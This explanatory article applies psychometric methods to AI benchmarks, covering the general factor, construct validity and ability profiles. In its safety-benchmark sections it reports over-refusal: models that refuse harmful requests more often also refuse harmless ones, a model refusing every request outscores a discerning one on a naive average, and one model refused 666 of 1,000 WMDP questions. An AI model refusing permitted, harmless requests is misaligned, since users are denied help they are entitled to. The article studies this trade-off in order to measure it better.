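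Psychologists have made some progress by following people over time, because mutualism predicts that being ahead in one ability speeds up growth in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) covered 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them tested twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model accounted for these changes better than a model based on *g*. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. They also simulated data of a similar size and found that their method would almost certainly have favoured a rival theory if that theory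 had been true.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Unlike people, AI models have a known size, usually given as the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that what looks like general ability is mostly a proxy for size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks in that benchmark were chosen because earlier models did worse on them than the average person.

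The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each task's scores from model size, and correlated the part of the scores that the curve didn't predict. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

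If size explains a share *s* of the variance in each of two tasks that correlate at *r*, the correlation that remains after accounting for size is (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). For the correlation to drop from 0.64 to 0.48, size would have to explain about 31% of the variance in each task. This is plausible, since the curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual tasks. But most of the correlation remained. The variance of the largest component fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of a total of 19, and it was still far larger than any other component.

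When Kearns ran a factor analysis on the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In his preferred model, the structured capabilities model, an AI model's size influences the factors directly, and the largest three account for 41%, 36% and 14%. He interprets them as simple counting and parsing, tasks that call for reasoning or intuition about meaning, and reasoning over many steps. He concludes that the general factor was illusory.

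However, Kearns's preferred model differs from the original in two ways. It adds the size of the AI models, and it transforms each score *B* to log[(*B* − *c*)/(1 − *B*)], where *c* is the score from random guessing. Kearns transformed the scores because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as size increases. The transformation stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. On a task with two options, a rise from 95% to 99% counts about five times as much as a rise from 75% to 79%. Kearns also fitted models with only one of the two changes.

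| Scores | Size included? | Largest factors' shares | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not given | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

With transformed scores, the factor splits almost identically whether or not the model includes size, so the transformation appears to cause the split. Adding size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, so size is a useful predictor, but these results don't show that it makes the general factor disappear.

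There are other reasons to doubt that the 72% factor reflected only model size. Size explained just 47% of the variation in it. The three factors that replaced it all rise with size, and Kearns allowed them to correlate. A general factor could still exist above them, as with Thurstone's primary abilities.

Kearns also tested whether his factors predict new tasks better than principal components do. He left out one task at a time, used the weaker 80% of models to learn how scores on that task depend on the factors or components, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his factors and 1.47 with principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. His test treated the two sets of errors as if they came from unrelated tasks. Pairing them by task suits the design better,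 but the difference is still not significant (*p* of about 0.18). Kearns also derived the components from raw scores and the factors from transformed ones, so even a clear advantage for the factors would not have shown that including size was responsible.

A more basic problem is that controlling for size can't show whether models have one general ability or many separate skills that improve together. The correlations between scores would fall in either case, because greater size could give a model more of a single ability or more room to learn many skills. Similarly, controlling for age would weaken the correlations between children's test scores, but it wouldn't show whether one ability grows with age or many do. Kearns says that his analysis can't support causal conclusions.

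### Release date and shared ancestry

A wide spread of release dates also raises the correlations between benchmarks, whatever causes the progress. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer analyzed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When Krakauer removed a linear time trend from the scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71.

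Time therefore explains some but not most of the general factor in these data. Adjusting for a straight-line trend may not remove all of time's effect, because progress sped up in 2024 and some of that shared acceleration would remain in the scores. The adjustment also leaves differences in size and budget between models released at the same time.

Krakauer also analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised, which would fit a contingent world. But four models are too few to show this, because even unrelated scores could easily produce a first component that accounts for about 60% of the variance.

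A different problem is that many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models, so thousands of entries can contain far fewer independent observations. For example, a leaderboard might contain 1,000 descendants of one base model and 1,000 of another that is two points better on every test. If scores within each family have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated between tests, any two tests would correlate at 0.5 across the leaderboard, entirely because of the difference between the two base models. Standard significance tests, which assume independent entries, would find overwhelming evidence for this correlation.

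This is why Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicate models before their analysis, but the remaining models still aren't independent. As Krakauer points out, developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and work towards the same known benchmarks. Human test takers also share schools and cultures, but models differ in that developers redesign them each year to score higher on the tests.

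### Rankings after equal training

The evidence so far has mostly weakened the case for a single ability, but experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) support it. They argued that one family of models may seem better than another only because it has had more practice on tasks like those in the test. To correct for this, they gave every model the same training for a task before comparing them.

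In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, then scored that copy on the same benchmark's test questions. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models, none with more than 14 billion parameters.

| | Before equal training | After equal training |
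|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

If ties are ignored, the rise in τ means that two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models' potential (what they can achieve after training) depends mainly on one latent factor, and that many of the other differences come from unequal preparation. The factor rises with the computing power used in the models' original training.

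Zhang and colleagues could largely predict how models would rank after fine-tuning from the base models alone, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply make models more alike. They ranked the base models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. This ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, probably because that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

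*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect without the training questions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. If this holds more widely, much of the disagreement between benchmarks reflects models' familiarity with a kind of task more than their knowledge.

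These results are good evidence that a common factor affects how much models can learn. They are weaker evidence for a single ability, because Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each copy on the same benchmark and didn't measure whether a model trained on mathematics also improved at medicine. A model with more computing power behind it might just be better at learning many separate skills. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range favours a large first component. After equal training, the two mathematics benchmarks still agreed more with each other (0.84) than with the other categories (0.66 to 0.77).

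The results also suggest that the deep world may describe a model's potential, and the contingent world its skills at release. Potential could depend mostly on one factor, while the released skills depend on what the developer chose to train. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune would care about its potential, but someone using it as released would care about the developer's choices.

### Experiments that could decide

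The most direct way to test the explanations is to train a model on one skill, such as mathematics, and measure its other skills, because the explanations imply different results.

| Explanation | Expected effect on other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One common ability | All rise, in proportion to their loadings |
| Overlapping bonds | Those that share components with mathematics rise |
| Mutualism | Skills that mathematics supports improve as training continues |
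| Separate skills, improved together | No change |

The training has to improve the model's mathematics in general. If the model only learned the format of one test, its other scores would stay the same even if models did have one general ability. Researchers would therefore need to check for gains on mathematics tests unlike the training material. They would also need to compare the model with a copy that received the same amount of training on something else, because any extra training might improve other skills or cause the model to forget them.

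Researchers could start with Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Scoring each of the 1,464 copies on the 23 benchmarks it was not trained for would take about 34,000 more test runs but no new training. The results would show, for each of the 61 models, how much training on one benchmark raises or lowers its scores on the others. To look for mutualism, researchers could apply Kievit and colleagues' approach to versions of models saved during training, and test whether models that are ahead in one skill then improve faster in another.

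Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that could not have appeared in their training data, and checking whether the results correlate with the general dimension. A single deep ability should help with unfamiliar tasks, whereas separately trained skills might not. Haznitrama and colleagues used basic cognitive tasks for a similar reason, having concluded that existing benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. Their picture puzzles correlated weakly with standard benchmarks, which suggests separate skills, but the result comes from only ten models, and some may have failed because they couldn't read the pictures accurately.

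Unfamiliar tasks are also hard to identify, because outsiders seldom know what a developer's training data contain. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, because benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Someone who collected only those benchmarks would underestimate how far general ability extends. A fairer test would fix the list of tasks before anyone had seen a model attempt them, and compare models of similar size and age that differ in their general scores.

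## Do benchmarks with different labels measure different things?

Labels such as "reasoning", "knowledge" and "safety" imply that each benchmark measures something separate. If one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, some of these labels may name much the same thing. Psychologists have the same worry about questionnaires and look for two kinds of evidence. A test has convergent validity if it correlates with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of different constructs.

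*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, as an example. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. But a model that is good at everything would also do well on both. To show that the benchmarks measure a distinct mathematical ability, researchers have to find that scores on the two correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other subjects.

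Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every score as a mixture of the trait and the procedure that measures it. *Teachers' Judgments of Students' School-Wellbeing, Social Inclusion, and Academic Self-Concept* shows how much the procedure, in this case who does the rating, can affect scores. Students and two of their teachers rated the same three traits. On any one trait, the students' ratings correlated with a teacher's at 0.26 to 0.39, while the two teachers' ratings correlated at 0.38 to 0.58. Ratings of different traits also correlated more strongly when they came from the same person.

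Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example below has tests of knowledge and reasoning, each in two formats. Ability and format each account for 40% of the variance in scores, error accounts for the other 20%, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5.

| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, written answers |
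|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.6 | | |
| Knowledge, written answers | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Reasoning, written answers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Tests of the same ability in different formats correlate at 0.4, while tests of different abilities in the same format correlate at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.6. An analyst who had only the multiple-choice tests would overestimate how closely knowledge and reasoning are related, and would need tests in the other format to discover the mistake.

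### Knowledge and reasoning

AI benchmarks rarely fill such a table, because nobody designed them to vary ability and format systematically. Few have also been validated well enough to serve as a standard for the others. Desai, Truong and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models whose size is public have between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each benchmark got one of 11 labels, based on how its creators or Stanford's HELM project described it. Four labels were for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven for aspects of safety.

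The researchers left out eight benchmarks whose rankings they considered unreliable. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether models followed the answer format. On one of these, bAbI, models were told to answer in a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

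Among the remaining capability benchmarks, leaving summarisation aside, pairs with the same label had the same average rank correlation as pairs with different labels, to two decimal places. Epoch AI's correlations, by contrast, were somewhat higher within categories than between them. The label "reasoning" may be too broad. In Desai and colleagues' data, it covers school mathematics, legal arguments, common sense and matching database records.

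They also tested whether pairs of benchmarks require one ability or two. For each pair, they took the same number of items from each benchmark, pooled the answers and hid 20% of them. They then fitted the Rasch model twice, once with a single ability for each AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared the two versions by how often each rated a hidden right answer as more likely to be right than a hidden wrong one. If the benchmarks measure different things, the version with two abilities should do this more often.

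| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusing harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Both answering harmless requests | 0.010 |
| One of each kind of request | 0.062 |

A gain of 0.011 means 11 more correct comparisons per 1,000. Separating knowledge from reasoning helps less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The last row shows that the method can detect a large difference when there is one. Desai and colleagues report very narrow margins of error, but these account only for the choice of items. A different set of models could change the figures by more than these margins.

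These results don't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability, because testing a wide range of models can hide a real distinction. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, a narrower ability shared by tests with the same label (with a variance of 0.25), and a part specific to the test (with a variance of 1).

| Variance of general ability | Correlation, same label | Correlation, different labels |
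|---|---|---|
| 4 (very different models) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 (similar models) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The labels are equally meaningful in both rows, but a study with 53 models could easily miss the difference in the first row. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for general ability, and suggest removing the first principal component from the scores before comparing labels. They also repeated the analysis separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones. The labels made no difference in either group, but both groups still mixed small and large models.

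It is also unclear how low the correlation between knowledge and reasoning should be. Requiring no correlation at all seems too strict, since nearly all human abilities correlate to some extent. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a theory that predicts which capabilities should be related. Such a theory would at least give them something to test, for instance that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with social intelligence.

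### Two halves of MMLU

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) looked for a similar distinction inside one benchmark. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which its designers divided into science and mathematics (STEM) and all others. Paquin and Jain expected the STEM questions to require more reasoning and the others more recall, although they note exceptions in both groups, such as college biology and formal logic. They used the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

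When they gave each model one ability for STEM and another for the rest, the two abilities correlated at 0.965. They also compared ordinary scores on the two parts. Measurement error lowers the correlation between any two scores, so they corrected for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

*r*<sub>corrected</sub> = *r<sub>xy</sub>* / √(*r<sub>xx</sub>r<sub>yy</sub>*)

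If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.9 between them becomes 1 after correcting for measurement error, meaning that the scores differ only because of that error. For the two parts of MMLU, the corrected correlation was 0.977, with an interval from 0.974 to 0.980, so the abilities they measure are very close but not identical.

The version with two abilities also predicted hidden answers better, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. But averaged over about 704,000 hidden answers, the improvement multiplies the probability assigned to the correct prediction by only 1.0003. With this much data, a statistical test can detect differences that few users of the benchmark would notice.

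Paquin and Jain then examined what makes the questions difficult by measuring nine features of each question's wording, including the length of its reasoning chain, grammatical complexity, word rarity and the share of named entities, such as people and places. They argued that if the two parts of MMLU measure the same thing, the same features should make questions harder in both. Only one difference passed their strictest test. Questions with more named entities tended to be harder in STEM, but not elsewhere.

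This is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. The nine features together explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across MMLU. Even a language model that read the whole question and its answer options predicted only about 13%. When Paquin and Jain allowed for the similarity of questions within a subject, their strictest joint test of all nine differences gave a borderline result (*p* = 0.06). A difference between STEM and other subjects also doesn't establish their conclusion that MMLU mainly measures factual recall, because both groups of subjects involve recall and reasoning.

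The practical effect is small for most models too. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 11 (22%) dropped out of the top 50 on STEM questions. But ranking the models on a random selection of the same number of questions displaced 14%, and ranking them on a random selection of whole subjects displaced 22%. Paquin and Jain therefore treat the displacement as a problem for users, not as evidence of separate abilities. For about five-sixths of the models, standings on the two abilities differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. One exception was Qwen2-72B, which stood 0.88 standard deviations higher in STEM. An overall MMLU score is a fair summary of most of these models but would mislead someone who wanted Qwen2-72B for scientific work.

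### One safety score, several behaviours

Capability benchmarks differ less than their labels suggest, but a single safety score hides differences between safety benchmarks. In Desai and colleagues' data, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Benchmarks that shared the label "bias", "refusal" or "safety detection" often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Estimating separate abilities for two benchmarks with the same label also improved predictions more for safety benchmarks (0.032) than for capability benchmarks (0.012).

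Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied this structure more closely, using eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with a two-parameter IRT model, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models that had a valid mark for every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. The one-factor model also fitted the data badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32.

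| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and the abilities they measure correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. It correlated negatively with the other two (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Desai and colleagues found the same conflict with a different set of models and more benchmarks, though their average correlation was weaker, at −0.42.

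An average of the three benchmarks hides this trade-off, as two invented models show.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Tells some of them apart | 70% | 70% | 55% | 65% |

The first model is useless but has the higher average. A developer could raise this kind of safety score by making a model refuse more requests of every type. The average also counts refusing harmful requests twice, because two of the three benchmarks measure nearly the same behaviour.

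The trade-off among these models is not inevitable. Even a correlation of −0.77 leaves about 40% of the variance on OR-Bench-Hard unexplained by the other benchmark, so some models are better than others at both. A model that could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones would get full marks on all three tests. Reporting the two behaviours separately would show whether a developer had made a model better at telling these requests apart or had only improved one behaviour while worsening the other.

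Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that the models' ranking on the average of the three benchmarks was harder to reproduce from a few items when high scores on one benchmark tended to go with low scores on another. A ranking estimated from 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the average, the correlation rose to 0.96.

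The reversed average is more consistent because it measures a single tendency, strictness. But few people would call it safety, since a model gains points by refusing harmless requests. A consistent score can therefore be a poor guide to what users want. Someone who cares about both behaviours can still average the original scores as a formative index, in which the parts define the score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask evaluators who do this to justify the weights, since these determine how many refusals of harmless requests offset one additional refusal of a harmful request.

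### How far to trust the three factors

The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence for any particular larger number. As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to the 5,055 items that still showed differences among the 134 AI models, then tested them on AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a second ability raised the log probability of the hidden answers by 14,718, a third by another 6,794 and a fourth by another 2,286. The two-ability model did best on another criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. The researchers regard at least two abilities as well established and use the third for description.

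The researchers also warn that the factors' names only summarise which benchmarks correlate, and that nobody has validated the factors as constructs. Do-Not-Answer, for example, consists of harmful requests, so "truthfulness" is an odd name for a factor that it helps to define. The third factor is even harder to interpret. Its two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight whose answers the researchers marked by searching for set phrases. The two may correlate because both test for contextual harm or because both were marked the same way. Campbell and Fiske's approach suggests an easy check: have an AI judge mark the AdvBench answers again and see whether the benchmark then falls under the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

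Weak correlations don't necessarily mean that safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score, which rates newborn babies by adding up five signs. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. Safety may likewise consist of several behaviours whose importance depends on the user and the setting. Spagliardi and colleagues considered it inappropriate to validate one safety benchmark against another because the benchmarks cover different harms. On this view, a developer can't assume that a model that avoids one kind of harm will avoid another.

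### When a safety benchmark measures reasoning

Scores on a benchmark may also correlate most strongly with scores on benchmarks that have a different label. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical item describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy.

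Desai and colleagues tested BBQ's bias label by comparing how strongly BBQ accuracy correlated with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ fits better with reasoning. The same test on OR-Bench, whose label they had no reason to doubt, clearly favoured the existing label over every capability label.

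A similar problem affects the fairness part of DecodingTrust, in which models read a description of a person and predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model loses points if its answers differ by race or gender. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, but the correlation with knowledge benchmarks was negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that models that know more about real inequalities may use that knowledge in their predictions. A model would then lose points for an accurate belief about society as well as for prejudice, and readers couldn't tell which from the score alone.

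*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, reached the same conclusion about BBQ with a different method. It applied multidimensional IRT to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying which questions measured what. The analysis found two main abilities, which Ai2 interpreted as general reasoning and safety, and found the same two when repeated from scratch.

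The table shows how seven of the benchmarks correlated with each ability. The signs in the safety column are reversed here because the direction of a fitted ability is arbitrary and Ai2's safety scale came out backwards.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
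| StrongReject | safety | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | safety | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Most of the benchmarks match their labels, which makes the exceptions more convincing. BBQ correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A 2023 factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues had already linked BBQ to reasoning, so three studies with different models and methods now agree. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a new model improves on BBQ, the most likely explanation is better reasoning, and its developer would need another test to show that it is less biased.

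WMDP tests knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ai2 counts any response without a correct answer as safe. More capable models have more of this knowledge, so they score worse. But a refusal also counts as safe. When Desai and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. Because the score doesn't separate refusals from missing knowledge, it can't show whether a developer has made a knowledgeable model safe.

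One benchmark can also mix several kinds of question. WildJailbreak has 2,250 items, of which 250 are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. Ai2 found that scores on these depended more on reasoning, while scores on the harmful requests depended more on safety. HarmBench's questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than the rest. For both benchmarks, separate scores for each type of question would be more informative than the total.

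The correlations in the table are probably somewhat too high, because Ai2 estimated the abilities from the same answers that make up the benchmark scores. Ai2 notes that all the models in its analysis were released by March 2025, and that a different set of benchmarks might produce different abilities. It is unsurprising that the analysis found reasoning and safety abilities, since six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety.

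BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 had held back, compared with 70% for a simpler method. The simpler method assumed that a model would do about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, which ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Some of the nine-point gain must come from accounting for difficulty, which an IRT model with one ability would also do, so the gain doesn't show that two abilities are better than one. When Ai2 ranked models by their predicted performance on unseen questions, the plain average score did slightly better than BenchMIRT. The second ability is more useful for explaining what a benchmark measures than for ranking models.

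### Does the format matter more than the subject?

The bias benchmarks come closest to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. If they measured these as two distinct kinds of bias, BBQ's gender score should agree with the gender scores from other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that it agreed with BBQ's race score instead. On average, the correlation between two scores from the same benchmark about different groups was 0.72 higher than the correlation between two scores from different benchmarks about the same group. The scores evidently depend far more on how a benchmark asks about bias than on which group it asks about.

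They then looked at formats more generally, using benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. They sorted these into three formats: multiple choice, written answers that must match a reference exactly, and written answers marked by an AI judge. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared label and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by an AI judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer had a positive effect.

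These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use an AI judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. Comparing judged with unjudged benchmarks is therefore almost the same as comparing refusal with capability, and the regression has little information for separating the two effects. The one refusal benchmark without an AI judge is a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. Its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. We would expect this if format mattered more than what a test is meant to measure, but it is a single case.

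Desai and colleagues did rule out the quirks of a particular judge as an explanation for the results. They had a second AI model mark four of the benchmarks again, and the difference between the effects of format and label stayed the same. To separate format from subject properly, researchers would need to put the same questions to the same models in several formats. To test refusal, for example, they could ask a model to respond to a harmful request, and also ask it to choose the better of two responses. A model might choose the safe response but not produce it, in which case the two formats would measure different things and a single label would be wrong for one of them.

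The developer of a new benchmark can check its label with much less computing than the roughly 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors that Desai and colleagues used to collect their data. They have published every model's answers and scores, so a developer could run the new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it most resembles before naming it.

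## What can an ability profile explain that a total cannot?

An ability profile gives a model a separate score for each of several abilities. Psychologists describe a profile by its level, scatter and shape. The level is the average of the scores, and the scatter is their standard deviation. The shape is the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that remains after we subtract the level from each score and divide by the scatter. The three invented models below all have the same level.

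| Model | Logical reasoning | Science knowledge | Verbal comprehension | Level | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.82 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.82 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A and B also have the same scatter but opposite shapes. Suppose we can place tasks on the same scales, and a model's chance of success is σ(ability − demand), as in the Rasch model. Half of a benchmark's items demand level-4 logical reasoning, and the other half level-4 science knowledge. A passes 73% of the reasoning items and 27% of the science items, B does the reverse, and C passes half of each. All three score 50% in total.

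To measure how much two profiles differ, we can add up the squared gaps between their scores. If *k* is the number of abilities, *M* a profile's level, *S* its scatter and *r* the correlation between the two profiles, the sum splits into three parts:

Σ(*x<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*)² = *k*(*M<sub>x</sub>* − *M<sub>y</sub>*)² + *k*(*S<sub>x</sub>* − *S<sub>y</sub>*)² + 2*kS<sub>x</sub>S<sub>y</sub>*(1 − *r*)

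The parts of the difference come from level, scatter and shape, in that order, and an equally weighted total reflects only level. A differs from C by 2, entirely because of scatter, and from B by 8, entirely because of shape.

The scatter and shape of a profile mean something only if a 4 in reasoning is in some sense equal to a 4 in science knowledge. IQ tests make scores comparable by expressing each one relative to the scores of other people the same age. If we scored AI models relative to one another, every profile would change whenever developers released new models.

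### Should the data choose the abilities?

Researchers can identify abilities from the data, using factor analysis or multidimensional IRT, or define them in advance from a theory of what tasks require.

A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index shows how much the abilities found in benchmark data can depend on assumptions. Its developers wanted to compare AI models with people. A single scale couldn't do this, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. The developers fitted four abilities to the benchmark scores of AI models and of several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs produced the same set only after the developers assumed that experts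 are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve.

The developers named each of the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on it most purely: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. By summer 2026 the best AI models scored above every human group on the science scale, although the developers think this mostly reflects breadth of recall. The models were about level with skilled generalists on agentic work, and probably above average people but below experts on fluid intelligence. In four of the ten runs, though, their fluid intelligence was below that of average people, so the profile isn't settled.

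Using four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than using one. But the data set included people, whose strengths differ sharply from those of AI models, so this result is weaker evidence that comparing AI models with one another requires four abilities.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) chose which abilities to measure in advance. They treated two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two are correlated in current models. They give reasoning as an example. Few models reasoned at length before answering until 2024, so a statistical analysis might not have separated different reasoning abilities, and would then have missed the change when models that did reason at length arrived.

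The approach assumes that a moderate number of basic capabilities underlies all cognitive tasks, as the *ADELE technical blog* puts it. The method does not guarantee that this is true. An analyst who chooses the abilities in advance can name them clearly, but has to show separately that the names describe what the tasks measure.

### How ADeLe rates a task

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates every item on 18 scales. Eleven are for general capabilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five are for areas of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual the item is, which affects whether a model could have memorised it, and how long it takes. Both can make an item harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions that count as one item are harder to get entirely right than a single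 addition, but the arithmetic is no harder. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can meet a demand at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. This rule is supposed to make a 4 in logic comparable to a 4 in science. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated it against people's success rates, so comparing two models on one ability is safer than comparing one model's scores on two abilities.

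OpenAI's GPT-4o model rates each item against one rubric at a time. Each rubric describes an ability and its levels, with three example items per level. The model reasons step by step, then gives a whole number from 0 to 5. One item about a 58-year-old man got a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, a 4 for natural sciences, a 3 for logical reasoning, a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. GPT-4o made 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

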